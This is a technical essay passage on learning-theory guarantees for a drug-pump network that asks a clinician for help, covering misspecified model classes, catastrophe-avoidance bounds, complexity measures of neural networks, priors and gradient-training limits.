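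The learner can ask less if it accepts larger errors. If it could choose its own inputs, it could pick them so that every other input is a weighted combination of them, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most $\sqrt{d}$. Errors of $D$ on the chosen inputs would then grow by a factor of at most $\sqrt{d}$. In the example, this limits the total error to about 0.33, which is too large for a probability of harm. The hospital also can't choose which patients arrive.

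Wiener and El-Yaniv (2015) proved a different guarantee for classifiers that may decline to answer. With high probability, whenever their classifier answers, it gives the same answer as the best classifier in its class. If "below 65" were the best stopping rule, such a guarantee would protect it from deletion. But the classifier would also repeat the best rule's errors, and a rule that is best overall can still be wrong about a rare patient.

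### Errors that grow over a treatment

A model's small errors at each step can add up to a large error over a whole treatment. Suppose its probability for any event in the next state can be off by up to $D$ at each decision. After $t$ decisions, its probabilities for the patient's condition can be off by up to $tD$. With 288 decisions in a day, $D$ = 0.001 and at most one unit of reward per decision, the predicted total reward can be off by about 41 units.

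Even a model class that can predict long-run value accurately may not be enough for efficient learning. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, warn that mild misspecification can cause a "catastrophic breakdown" of theoretical guarantees, citing work by Du and colleagues and by Lattimore and colleagues. In a decision tree, for example, an agent makes 20 choices in a row, each between two actions, and only one of the roughly one million possible sequences earns a reward. The value of an action is 1 if the agent is still on the right path after taking it, and 0 otherwise. If each action in the tree has its own vector of about 5,500 features, and these vectors are nearly at right angles to one another, a linear function at each step can predict all these values to within 0.1. But the agent doesn't know which linear function does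 this, and it may still need about a million attempts to find the reward.

A mentor who knew the path could show it in one demonstration of 20 actions. This suggests that asking for help might remove the need for an accurate model class.

*Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes another method that works when no model in the class is exactly right. The method is iterative and can use any online learning algorithm whose average loss approaches that of the best model in the class. It finds a near-optimal policy if some model achieves a low training error and the learner has access to a good exploration distribution. For the pump, exploring means giving real patients doses that the clinician might not have chosen.

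### Learning from an expert outside the class

Jia and colleagues studied learners that receive a class of policies, such as all those a certain network can represent, and try to do nearly as well as the best of them. This guarantee is agnostic because the class need not contain an optimal policy. They measure the difficulty of a class by its spanning capacity, $C$, which is the largest number of state-action pairs that its policies can together reach at a single step of a deterministic environment.

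For a policy class with spanning capacity $C$, a learner with a simulator that can start from any state needs at least on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ samples to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. About $H$ times as many are enough, up to a logarithmic factor, where $H$ is the number of decisions in an episode. Without a simulator, a small $C$ does not guarantee efficient learning. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also studies different kinds of access to the environment. Most network classes include linear policies with two inputs, which already have a spanning capacity on the order of $2^H$.

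To get around this, Jia and colleagues add an expert. The learner can query the expert for the total reward to expect if the learner takes a certain action now and the expert makes all later decisions. In the hospital, the clinician would have to estimate how well the patient would do if the network set this dose and she then took over.

Theorem 8 covers the case in which the expert's policy is in the class. With $A$ possible actions and a class $\Pi$, an existing algorithm called AggreVaTe comes within $\varepsilon$ of the expert using on the order of

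$$\frac{A^2H^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta}$$

episodes and the same number of questions. The spanning capacity no longer appears. With two actions, 40 decisions per episode, 2³⁹ policies, $\varepsilon$ = ¼ and $\delta$ = 0.01, this comes to about 3.2 million questions, ignoring constant factors. That is few compared with the 550 billion policies, but more than the pump's million decisions.

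Jia and colleagues sketch a proof that this advantage can disappear if the expert's policy is outside the class (Theorem 9). In their example, the learner makes a series of two-way choices that lead to one of many branches. On one secret branch, a single action earns the reward. Every other branch leads to a random final situation in which one of two actions earns the reward, with no pattern to which one.

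The expert knows which action is correct in every final situation, so she can recover from almost any earlier choice. When the learner asks about an early choice, she always says that both actions lead to the full reward. But the learner can't recover this way, because it would need to learn the correct actions for a huge number of final situations. Each policy in its class follows a fixed sequence of choices, and only one reaches the secret branch and takes the right action there. The expert's answers about the early choices don't help the learner find that policy. The learner needs on the order of $C$ samples from a simulator or $C$ questions to the expert, or about 550 billion in the example above.

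The class in this example contains a policy that earns as much as the expert, so even a class with an excellent policy can fail if it doesn't contain the expert's own. A clinician could similarly mislead the pump's network by approving a risky dose because she knows how to treat the side effects. If the network can't represent that treatment, it may learn to give the dose and then fail to manage the side effects.

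Theorem 9 doesn't rule out safe deferral, though. If the learner let the expert choose the last two actions of every episode, it would always earn the full reward, but it would never stop asking the expert. Theorem 8 covers only the final policy, so it doesn't guarantee patients' safety during training.

### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved a guarantee that does cover the learning period. At each step the agent sees an input, then either acts or asks the mentor, who has a fixed policy $\pi^m$ and shows the action it prescribes. The payoff $\mu_t(x, y)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$ if the agent takes action $y$ on input $x$. The agent never sees these payoffs. Its regret is the mentor's chance of getting through all $T$ steps without a catastrophe, minus its own:

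$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

Instead of a prior, Plaut and colleagues rely on an assumption they call local generalization. If the mentor would take a certain action for a similar input, then that action is nearly as safe for the current one:

$$\left|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\right| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

Suppose $L$ is 0.1 and the clinician has already answered the pump's query about a patient whose readings differ from the current patient's by 0.01 on some suitable scale. Copying that answer for the current patient then adds at most 0.001 to the risk of catastrophe.

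This assumption is not enough. Plaut and colleagues proved that if an agent asks its mentor less and less often, its worst-case regret approaches one as $T$ grows, so the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. To prove this, they divide the inputs between 0 and 1 into many small sections, each with its own correct action. The wrong action is safe at the edges of a section and slightly dangerous in the middle, and the agent learns nothing about the other sections from an answer about one.

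With a million decisions, 10,000 sections and $L$ = 1, each wrong action adds an average risk of 0.000025. An agent that asks 1,000 questions must guess in at least 9,000 of the sections and gets about half of them wrong, which leads to around 450,000 wrong decisions. The chance of surviving all of them is about one in 77,000.

The agent therefore also needs to know something about the mentor's policy. Plaut and colleagues assume that the policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary sense. The class must have either a finite Littlestone dimension, which allows any sequence of inputs, or a finite VC dimension, provided that the inputs are not too concentrated. Both dimensions measure how many combinations of answers a class can produce. Simple thresholds have an infinite Littlestone dimension, so a clinician's stopping rule would require the second option, in which the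 inputs come from distributions that are never more than $1/\sigma$ times as dense as the uniform one. If most patients have nearly identical readings, $\sigma$ is small and the bound is weak.

Their algorithm combines two parts:

1. It keeps a finite list of policies that approximates the class, with a weight for each. It asks the mentor at random steps and reduces the weights of the policies that got the answer wrong. At the other steps, it draws a policy according to these weights, and that policy proposes an action.
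2. Before taking the proposed action, it looks for the nearest earlier input for which the mentor showed that same action. If that input is more than a distance $r$ away, it asks the mentor instead.

The first part limits the number of mistakes the agent makes, and the second limits the severity of each. Local generalization implies that an action that passes the distance check adds a risk of at most $Lr$.

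With inputs described by $n$ features, a class of dimension $d$ and two possible actions, Plaut and colleagues prove that the expected regret is of order

$$\frac{dL}{\sigma}\,T^{-1/(2n+1)}\ln T$$

The expected number of questions is of order

$$T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}\left(\frac{d}{\sigma}\ln T + \mathrm{diam}(x)^n\right)$$

where $\mathrm{diam}(x)$ is the largest distance between any two inputs. Both the regret and the share of decisions that require a question go to zero as $T$ grows. A similar bound holds for more than two actions. The powers of $T$ show how much the number of features matters over a million decisions:

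| Features | Factor in the regret | Factor in the number of questions | Distance $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 534,000 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 845,000 | 0.51 |

With 20 features, the factor in the regret falls to 0.01 only after 10⁸² decisions, so the hospital would need to summarize each patient in a few numbers that still satisfy local generalization. Plaut and colleagues point out that any suitable representation will do, and that an out-of-distribution detector could replace the distance check. But a network's internal representation might place a patient with failing kidneys next to a healthy one, and local generalization would then fail in a case where the hospital needs it.

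### If the mentor's policy is not quite in the class

The theorem still assumes realizability, though only for the mentor's policy. Its proof suggests that a small violation would do limited damage. The first part of the algorithm makes few more mistakes than the best policy on its list. If that policy disagrees with the clinician on $M$ of the million inputs, the agent may make about $M$ extra mistakes. The distance check doesn't use the policy class at all, so the added risk from each mistake is still at most $Lr$, and the total is at most about

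$$M L r$$

With one feature, $r$ is 0.0001. If $L$ is 0.1 and the best policy is wrong on 1,000 of the million inputs, the extra risk of catastrophe is about 1 percent, and the clinician may have to answer up to about 1,000 more questions. With 20 features, the same formula gives 51, which is too large to limit the risk.

A Bayesian agent or a KWIK learner has no such protection, because a hypothesis that survives can be wrong by any amount. Here the hospital needs a similarity measure it can trust and a policy that rarely disagrees with the clinician, which it can test on past records. The guarantee depends mostly on the similarity assumption. Without it, a single mistake could be fatal, and Plaut and colleagues prove that no agent can reliably avoid all mistakes while asking for help ever more rarely, even with a finite VC dimension and well-spread inputs.

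The 2024 guarantee is also limited because it compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of inputs. If a poor dose makes the patient sicker, the theorem compares only how well the agent and the mentor would then treat the sicker patient. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) removes this limitation by letting the agent and the mentor start in the same state and follow separate paths. Its guarantee covers environments with infinitely many states, irreversible actions and no resets. Under local generalization and standard assumptions about a known policy class, the agent's shortfall in total reward relative to the mentor and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than $T$.

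The shortfall grows like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. For a million decisions that each earn at most one unit of reward, this is about 32,000 units with one feature and 720,000 with 20, ignoring constants. If a catastrophe halfway through ended all later rewards, a shortfall of 32,000 would limit its probability to about 6 percent. But one patient's death would not end later rewards, because the pump would go on to treat others. Unless the hospital set a very large penalty for each death, this guarantee would allow many deaths.

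The most promising option for the pump is therefore the 2024 guarantee with a few well-chosen features, though nobody has proved the version that allows for disagreements with the clinician.

| Guarantee | What it assumes | Error in the class that it tolerates | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, finite class | The truth is in the class | None | Up to $\lvert H\rvert-1$ questions |
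| The same learner with a margin | A known $D$ that holds for every input | Up to $D$ | As many questions, and errors of up to $2D$ |
| Szita and Szepesvári | An efficient learner in the relaxed sense | Nonzero approximation error | Learning can be much slower |
| Wiener and El-Yaniv | A training sample | Any | The classifier copies the best rule's errors |
| *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* | A model with low training error | Small | A good exploration distribution |
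| Jia and colleagues, with an expert | The expert's policy is in the class | None; outside the class the cost can rise to order $C$ | Order $A^2H^2/\varepsilon^2$ questions, times a logarithm |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Local generalization, and the mentor's policy is in a known, learnable class | None proved, though the proof suggests a few disagreements | Questions at most decisions if there are many features |
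| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | Local generalization and a known policy class | None proved | A shortfall in reward that grows with $T$ |

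## What a larger network class costs the guarantee

If the hospital worries that no policy in its class is close enough to the clinician's, it can choose a larger network. The closest policy in the larger class will be at least as close as before, and may be closer. But the larger class contains more wrong policies for the data to rule out, so the bounds on failures and questions grow.

### Prior weight

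Adding hypotheses to a Bayesian learner's class lowers the prior weight of the existing ones, including the true one. Cohen and colleagues point out that $\alpha$ must be smaller than the true policy's weight $w$, which makes their bound on the imitator's questions effectively proportional to $1/w^4$. With equal weights, doubling the number of policies multiplies the bound by 16. They don't know whether a better rate is possible. The expected log-loss of a full Bayesian mixture grows only with $\ln(1/w)$, so the same doubling adds about 0.7 nats.

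Even the logarithm is large for a big network. A network with 10⁸ weights of 16 bits each has $2^{1.6 \times 10^9}$ possible settings. Under a uniform prior, $\ln(1/w)$ for one setting is 1.1 billion nats, or 1,100 nats for each of the pump's million decisions. By comparison, a learner that always gave ten possible drug rates equal probability would lose only 2.3 nats per decision. If the clinician always picks the same rate in the same situation, each of her answers splits the settings into at most ten groups. Even if every answer split them evenly into ten, it would take about 480 million answers to single out one setting.

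Kosoy makes this scaling part of what realizability means for a Bayesian. In a worst-case bound, realizability means only that the true environment is in the class. In a Bayesian bound, it means that the guarantee scales with the truth's prior probability, as if someone had drawn the environment at random from the prior. To see why, suppose an agent fails with probability $\delta$ on average over environments drawn from the prior. Then

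$$\delta = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,P_\nu(\text{failure}) \;\ge\; w(\mu)\,P_\mu(\text{failure})$$

so in the true environment $\mu$ it fails with a probability of at most $\delta/w(\mu)$. If $\delta$ is 10⁻⁸ and the truth has a weight of 10⁻⁶, that is 1 percent. If the truth has a weight of 10⁻⁹, the bound exceeds one and guarantees nothing.

### VC dimension

Without a prior, guarantees measure the class in other ways. For example, suppose blood pressure takes 60 possible values, from 41 to 100, and each rule stops the drug below some threshold. There are 61 such rules, including "always stop" and "never stop".

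The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of inputs to which it can give every combination of yes-or-no answers. For the 61 rules it is 1, because no rule stops the drug at 70 and continues it at 60. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proves that the largest VC dimension of a ReLU network with $W$ weights and $L$ layers is of order $WL\log W$, unless the network is extremely deep for its size. With 10⁸ weights and 20 layers, this is about 5 × 10¹⁰, ignoring constants.

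The VC dimension can exceed the number of weights because one weight can store many answers. In Bartlett and colleagues' construction, the binary digits of a weight are a list of yes-or-no answers, and later layers read off the digit for the given input. This requires very precise weights. With 16 bits per weight, the network can compute at most $2^{1.6 \times 10^9}$ functions, so its VC dimension is at most 1.6 billion, which is still 1,600 times the number of decisions the pump will make.

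The guarantee Plaut and colleagues proved in 2024 depends on VC dimension through $N$, the number of policies on their algorithm's list. If the algorithm asks at random with probability $p$, then before the distance check it makes, in expectation, at most $2\ln N/p^2$ more mistakes than the best policy on the list. With one feature and a million decisions, their settings give $p$ = 0.1, so the excess is at most $200\ln N$. For a class of VC dimension $d$, the list can have up to $410{,}000^d$ policies, so each unit of $d$ raises this bound by at most about 2,600 mistakes. The running time is at least proportional to $N$, which could be about 10⁵⁶ for $d$ = 10.

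The hospital can use this bound to weigh a better fit against a larger class. Suppose it considers very small networks with 16-bit weights, that a better fit reduces the best policy's disagreements with the clinician as shown below, and that each mistake that passes the distance check adds a risk of at most 10⁻⁵.

| Weights in the network | Best policy's disagreements in a million decisions | Bound on the excess mistakes | Bound on the added risk of catastrophe |
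|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 2,200 | 22% |
| 4 | 3,000 | 8,900 | 12% |
| 16 | 500 | 35,500 | 36% |

The largest network fits best, but the network with four weights has the best bound. With 10⁸ weights, the bound on excess mistakes would be 220 billion. Asking at random half the time would reduce it to about 9 billion, still far more than the number of decisions.

### Littlestone dimension

For arbitrary sequences of inputs, that guarantee depends instead on the Littlestone dimension, which *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) defines using a binary tree. Each node of the tree is an input, and its two branches are the two possible answers. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree in which every path agrees with some function in the class. It equals the smallest limit on mistakes that a learner can guarantee when the true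 function is in the class.

For the 61 stopping rules, the dimension is 5. An adversary can present the middle reading among those still in doubt and contradict the learner's guess, which leaves about half the rules. On a continuous scale the adversary can always find another middle reading, so the dimension is infinite. However, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) gives an example of an infinite class with a small dimension: the functions that return "yes" at exactly one real number. A learner can predict "no" until its first mistake, which reveals the number, so the dimension is 1.

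*Online Learning of Neural Networks* (Daniely, Mehalel and Mossel, 2025) studies networks whose units output only a sign. Even when the target network takes a single number as input and has one output unit, an adversary can force the learner to make any number of mistakes. The number of mistakes can be bounded if every input is at least a distance $\gamma$ from where any unit in the first hidden layer switches sign. For some networks, it is still exponential in the input dimension.

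The bound improves if the target has a simple structure. If its output depends on only $k$ unknown combinations of the inputs, Daniely and colleagues prove a mistake bound of about $(1.5/\gamma)^{k+2}$. With $\gamma$ = 0.1, that is about 51,000 mistakes for two combinations and 11 million for four. If every unit in all $L$ layers keeps a margin of $\gamma$, the bound is of order $1/\gamma^{4L+2}$. With $\gamma$ = ½, this is about 1,000 for two layers and 4 × 10¹² for ten. Both formulas leave out logarithmic factors, and neither bound depends on the number of units.

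These bounds assume that the labels come from a network in the class. If an adversary alters some labels, a bound of $M$ mistakes over $T$ decisions becomes a bound of order $\sqrt{MT}$ on the number of mistakes beyond the number of altered labels. With $M$ = 51,000 and a million decisions, there could be about 225,000 of these additional mistakes.

According to *Mistake-bounded online learning with operation caps* (2025), a learner can guarantee a finite total error for several kinds of one-layer networks that predict numbers, but not for those with two or more layers, even if they have only a few neurons.

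### Eluder dimension

The eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced to analyse exploration, measures how long a learner can remain unsure about the next answer. In the version that Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, use, it is essentially the length of the longest sequence of inputs $x_i$ and functions $f_i$ for which

$$|f_i(x_i) - f^*(x_i)| > \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{j<i}\bigl(f_i(x_j) - f^*(x_j)\bigr)^2 \le \varepsilon^2$$

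where $f^*$ is the truth. At every step, some function still fits all the earlier answers closely but is wrong about the next one.

For the 61 stopping rules, the eluder dimension is 60. Suppose the clinician never stops the drug, and the readings fall from 100 to 41 one point at a time. Each time she continues the drug, she rules out one more threshold, but the remaining rules still differ on the next reading. A KWIK learner must therefore ask all 60 times, while a learner that may guess can make at most five mistakes.

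For linear functions of $d$ features, the eluder dimension is only of order $d\log(R/\varepsilon)$, where $R$ limits the size of the weights. For a single ReLU unit with $d$ inputs, Li, Foster and colleagues prove that it is at least

$$\left(\frac{R}{4\varepsilon}\right)^{d/2}$$

With 20 inputs, $R$ = 1 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, this is about 9.5 × 10¹³. The unit has only 21 parameters, but its offset can keep its output at zero everywhere except in a small patch of inputs. The proof packs a huge number of these patches into the input space. If the true output is zero everywhere, each observed zero rules out a bump in one patch, but a bump is still possible in the others. To predict to within 0.005, a KWIK learner would therefore have to request the true output in every patch.

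Dong, Yang and Ma (2021) independently proved the same kind of lower bound in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*. *A Unified Model and Dimension for Interactive Estimation* (2023) proposes a measure that never exceeds the eluder dimension, but for ReLU functions it also grows exponentially with the input dimension.

| Measure | 61 stopping rules | Neural networks |
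|---|---|---|
| $\ln(1/w)$ under a uniform prior | 4.1 nats | 1.1 × 10⁹ nats for 10⁸ weights of 16 bits |
| VC dimension | 1 | At most 1.6 × 10⁹ for the same network |
| Littlestone dimension | 5 | At most 1.6 × 10⁹ for the same network; infinite for one sign unit with unlimited precision and no margin |
| Eluder dimension | 60 | At least 9.5 × 10¹³ for one ReLU unit with 20 inputs, at $\varepsilon$ = 0.01 |

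### Why the number of weights is the wrong measure

A defender of the capacity argument can reply that a class with many functions may still be easy to learn. For example, a parity function takes a list of yes-or-no readings and outputs whether the number of "yes" readings in a fixed subset is even or odd. With 20 readings there are about a million parity functions, but Li, Foster and colleagues show that the class has eluder dimension at most 20.

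The uniform prior over settings is also misleading, because many settings compute the same function. If 1,000 weights must have specific values to compute a function and the rest can take any value, the function's total prior probability is at least $2^{-16{,}000}$, whether the network has a hundred thousand weights or a hundred million. The hospital can also give half of the prior to small networks and half to large ones. If a small network is the true model, including the large ones then only halves its prior probability, which lowers its log probability by 0.7 nats.

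Prediction requires only enough prior probability near the truth. Schwartz (1965), in *On Bayes Procedures*, studied priors that give positive total probability to the hypotheses within KL divergence $\varepsilon$ of the truth, for every $\varepsilon > 0$. For independent observations, the posterior then concentrates on any neighbourhood of the truth that statistical tests can distinguish from the alternatives. No single hypothesis needs positive probability, which matters for networks with continuous weights.

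We can also put a price on this. Let $B_\varepsilon$ be the set of models that lose at most $\varepsilon$ nats per step on average. The mixture inequality applies to the whole set at once:

$$D_T(\mu\,\|\,\xi) \;\le\; \ln\frac{1}{w(B_\varepsilon)} + T\varepsilon$$

A larger $\varepsilon$ means more prior weight but a worse fit. Barron and Cover (1991), in *Minimum Complexity Density Estimation*, analysed a similar balance for $n$ independent observations, choosing the hypothesis $q$ that minimizes

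$$\frac{L(q)}{n} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

where $p$ is the truth and $L(q)$ is the length of a description of $q$, in nats. A larger class costs almost nothing here if the simple hypotheses keep their short descriptions.

Suppose that only 1,000 combinations of the weights matter near the truth, and that $w(B_\varepsilon)$ is about $\varepsilon^{500}$. For a million decisions, the bound on the total loss is smallest at $\varepsilon = 0.0005$, where it is about 4,300 nats. That is 0.0043 nats per decision, compared with 1,100 nats per decision under the uniform prior.

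Several theorems show that suitable priors over deep networks put enough weight near smooth functions. Polson and Ročková (2018), in *Posterior Concentration for Sparse Deep Learning*, used a prior that sets most weights to zero. For a function of $d$ inputs with smoothness $s$, the typical posterior error after $n$ observations shrinks like $n^{-s/(2s+d)}$, up to logarithmic factors. Castillo and Egels (2024), in *Posterior and Variational Inference for Deep Neural Networks With Heavy-tailed Weights*, obtained near-optimal rates without forcing weights to zero, using a prior that allows a few weights to be very large.

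These rates still depend on the target. With 20 inputs and $s$ = 2, reducing the error to 0.1 takes about 10¹² observations, ignoring constants. If the target depends on only four combinations of the inputs and the prior adapts to that structure, about 10,000 observations are enough. The errors are also averages over the inputs, so the error can be much larger for a patient with unusual inputs.

PAC-Bayes bounds apply the same idea to trained networks. We choose a prior $P$ over networks before seeing the $n$ training examples, and training produces a distribution $Q$. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the average training error $\hat e$ and true error $e$ of networks drawn from $Q$ satisfy

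$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat e\,\|\,e) \;\le\; \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{n}$$

where kl is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no events with those probabilities. If $Q$ is the prior restricted to a set $B$, then $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is exactly $\ln(1/P(B))$.

In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) trained a network with about 471,000 parameters on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. The divergence was only about 5,100 nats, and the resulting error bound was 16 percent, compared with a measured error of about 3 percent. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) obtained bounds for much larger networks by compressing them, and found that larger models compressed better and had tighter bounds.

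This is strong evidence against counting weights. But at a 16 percent error rate, the pump could make 160,000 wrong decisions in its lifetime. The bound also assumes that examples are independent and come from the same distribution as the training data.

### Prior mass in a deferral guarantee

Prior weight near the truth can also help the pessimistic agent. The earlier limit on how far a model's weight can fall applied when every true probability was at most $e^\varepsilon$ times the model's. It also applies to the total weight of a set $B$ of such models. If $B$ has posterior weight above $1-\beta$, the agent's top set must contain a member of $B$. The safety guarantee requires the same to hold for a set of disaster twins.

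The imitator gets less benefit because it compares each policy's weight with $\alpha$. If a trillion nearly identical policies split a weight of 1 percent evenly, each gets 10⁻¹⁴, and all of them may fall outside the top set. To avoid this, the hospital would first have to group similar policies and treat each group as one hypothesis.

A small prior weight also hurts the pessimistic agent much more than it hurts a predictor. In the example with 1,000 combinations of weights, the set near the truth has a prior weight of about 10⁻¹⁶⁵⁰. A predictor's extra loss is the negative logarithm of that prior weight, about 3,800 nats over a million decisions. The pessimistic agent needs $1-\beta$ to be at most about 10⁻¹⁶⁵², and smaller still for the twins. An agent that cautious would hardly ever depart from what the clinician does.

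### Letting the mentor act first

As a remedy, Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose the first $N$ actions and using the agent's posterior after those actions as the prior for the theorem. They expect this could make the truth's weight "quite large" in practice.

How quickly the true hypothesis gains weight depends on what the wrong ones predict. Cohen and colleagues explain that, for the imitator, if half of the policies by weight confidently predict one action and half another, the true policy's weight nearly doubles in one step. If this keeps happening, a weight of 10⁻⁶ rises to nearly one in 20 steps, and a weight of 10⁻¹⁶⁵⁰ does so in about 5,500. The hundred pumps make 5,500 decisions in under five hours.

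They also describe a case in which the method works slowly. Many policies of similar weight almost agree with the true one, but one differs at the first step, another at the second, and so on, so each step rules out only one policy. With a million equally weighted policies, a thousand mentor-led steps raise the true policy's weight from one in 1,000,000 to one in 999,000. The clinician would have to make 999,900 decisions, nearly the pump's whole lifetime, to raise it to 1 percent. Policies that differ from hers only for rare patients create a similar problem.

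The pessimistic agent can learn from the clinician's actions only how patients respond to doses she is willing to give, so models that disagree only about other doses keep the same relative weights. An initial run also doesn't change the ratio $c_E$ between the disaster twin and the truth unless the event $E$ happens. If the truth's weight rises from 10⁻⁶ to nearly one and the ratio is one thousandth, the required $1-\beta$ rises from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. This is a big improvement, but the hospital still has to know the ratio.

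### Whether pre-training has the same effect

Developers usually pre-train large networks on a broad collection of text or other data before adapting them to a task. Pre-training might serve the same purpose as the mentor-led steps by ruling out implausible hypotheses before the network is used in the hospital.

Some evidence suggests that pre-training concentrates the useful possibilities. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) adapted RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model, to recognize paraphrases. They adjusted only 200 numbers, which a random projection spread over all the weights, and reached 90 percent of the performance of full fine-tuning. At 16 bits each, 200 numbers take 3,200 bits, compared with 1.6 billion for a network with 10⁸ weights. But a uniform prior over those 3,200 bits would still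 give each setting a probability of only about 10⁻⁹⁶³, and the result concerns average performance on one task.

The limit on how far the true policy's weight can fall holds only for data that come from that policy. It therefore covers mentor-led steps but not pre-training on textbooks and other hospitals' records, which come from other people's policies. If those data favour a standard dosing rule over this clinician's policy by 0.01 nats per example, 10,000 examples reduce her policy's weight relative to the standard rule by a factor of about 10⁴³. The hospital may prefer the standard rule, but a guarantee comparing the agent with this clinician would start from a much worse prior.

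A Bayesian could limit the damage by splitting the prior equally between the pre-trained distribution and the original one. The true policy would then keep at least half of its original prior probability. Ordinary pre-training produces only one setting of the network's parameters, so it doesn't provide this mixture.

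## Checking whether gradient training reaches the near-correct model

Suppose some setting of the pump network's weights gives a near-correct model of the clinician. Training follows one path from a random starting point rather than searching every setting. It usually does this by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of records. Premise 4 requires the path to end near the good setting, and the approximation theorems don't cover where it ends.

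### Why very wide networks fit their data

Let $u$ be the list of the network's outputs on the $n$ training records and $y$ the list of correct outputs. If training continuously lowers half the squared error, the outputs follow the equation

$$\frac{du}{dt} = -K(u-y), \qquad K_{ij} = \nabla_\theta f(x_i)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x_j)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The entry $K_{ij}$ measures how far a weight change that corrects the output on record $j$ also moves the output on record $i$. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, named this matrix and showed that it stays constant during training in the limit of infinite width. In a very wide network, so many units share the work that each weight barely moves, and the gradients barely change. If the smallest eigenvalue of $K$ is some $\lambda > 0$, the squared error shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-2\lambda t}$,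 so it goes to zero.

For example, suppose two patients have similar readings, so that $K$ has ones on its diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1. The part of the error that the two patients share shrinks by a factor of a thousand in 3.6 units of time, while the part in which they differ takes 69 units to shrink as much, so the network learns what similar patients have in common much faster than what distinguishes them.

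*Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Zhai and colleagues, 2018) proves a version for finite-width networks with one hidden layer. The proof requires a width that grows like $n^6/\lambda^4$, and for 50,000 records $n^6$ alone is about 1.6 × 10²⁸. Later proofs require much smaller widths. Practical networks often fit their data at ordinary widths, but their gradients change considerably during training, which lets them learn new features. The constant-kernel theory then no longer predicts which model training reaches.

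The convergence proof puts no condition on the labels $y$. The same network would reach zero error if someone shuffled the recorded doses among the patients at random, so zero training error is poor evidence that training found the good model. In the infinite-width limit, we can calculate what it did find. If the network computed $f_0$ before training, it ends with

$$f(x) = f_0(x) + k(x)^{\top}K^{-1}\bigl(y - f_0(X)\bigr)$$

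where $f_0(X)$ lists the initial outputs on the records and $k(x)$ lists the kernel values between a new patient $x$ and each record. If those values are all near zero, training has hardly changed the network's answer for that patient, which remains a product of the random initial weights.

### When the gradient carries no signal

Gradient training can fail even when the model class contains the true function. This happens with parity functions, such as whether an even number of readings in a hidden subset are "yes". Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, 2017) picked the subset at random from $d$ readings and trained a network with one hidden layer of $10d$ units, more than enough to represent every parity. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as $d$ grew. At around 30 readings, the network did no better than chance after a reasonable training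 time.

Parity gives no partial credit. If 15 readings matter, a rule that uses 14 of them is right exactly half the time, so no small improvement points the way to the correct rule. To see this in the gradient, let $p_w(x)$ be the network's prediction and $h$ the target. For squared error, the gradient is

$$\nabla F_h(w) = \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[p_w(x)\nabla p_w(x)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[h(x)\nabla p_w(x)\bigr]$$

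Only the second term depends on the target. Any two different parities are uncorrelated over random inputs, and a fixed function can't correlate strongly with many mutually uncorrelated ones. Its squared correlations with all $2^d$ parities add up to at most its own mean square. Averaged over the possible targets, the variance of the gradient is therefore at most

$$\frac{G(w)^2}{2^d}$$

where $G(w)^2$ is an upper limit on the mean squared length of $\nabla p_w(x)$.

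With 30 readings, the part of the gradient that depends on the hidden subset, the signal, is typically at most $G/32{,}768$. A batch of $B$ examples can add random noise of about $G/\sqrt{B}$, so it would take a batch of around a billion examples to bring the noise down to the size of the signal. With 60 readings, the signal is about a billionth of $G$, smaller than the relative rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic. The division by $2^d$ applies to every differentiable network, whatever its depth or width. Yet a method that treats each record as an equation in arithmetic modulo 2 would typically find the subset from a few more than 30 records when there are 30 readings.

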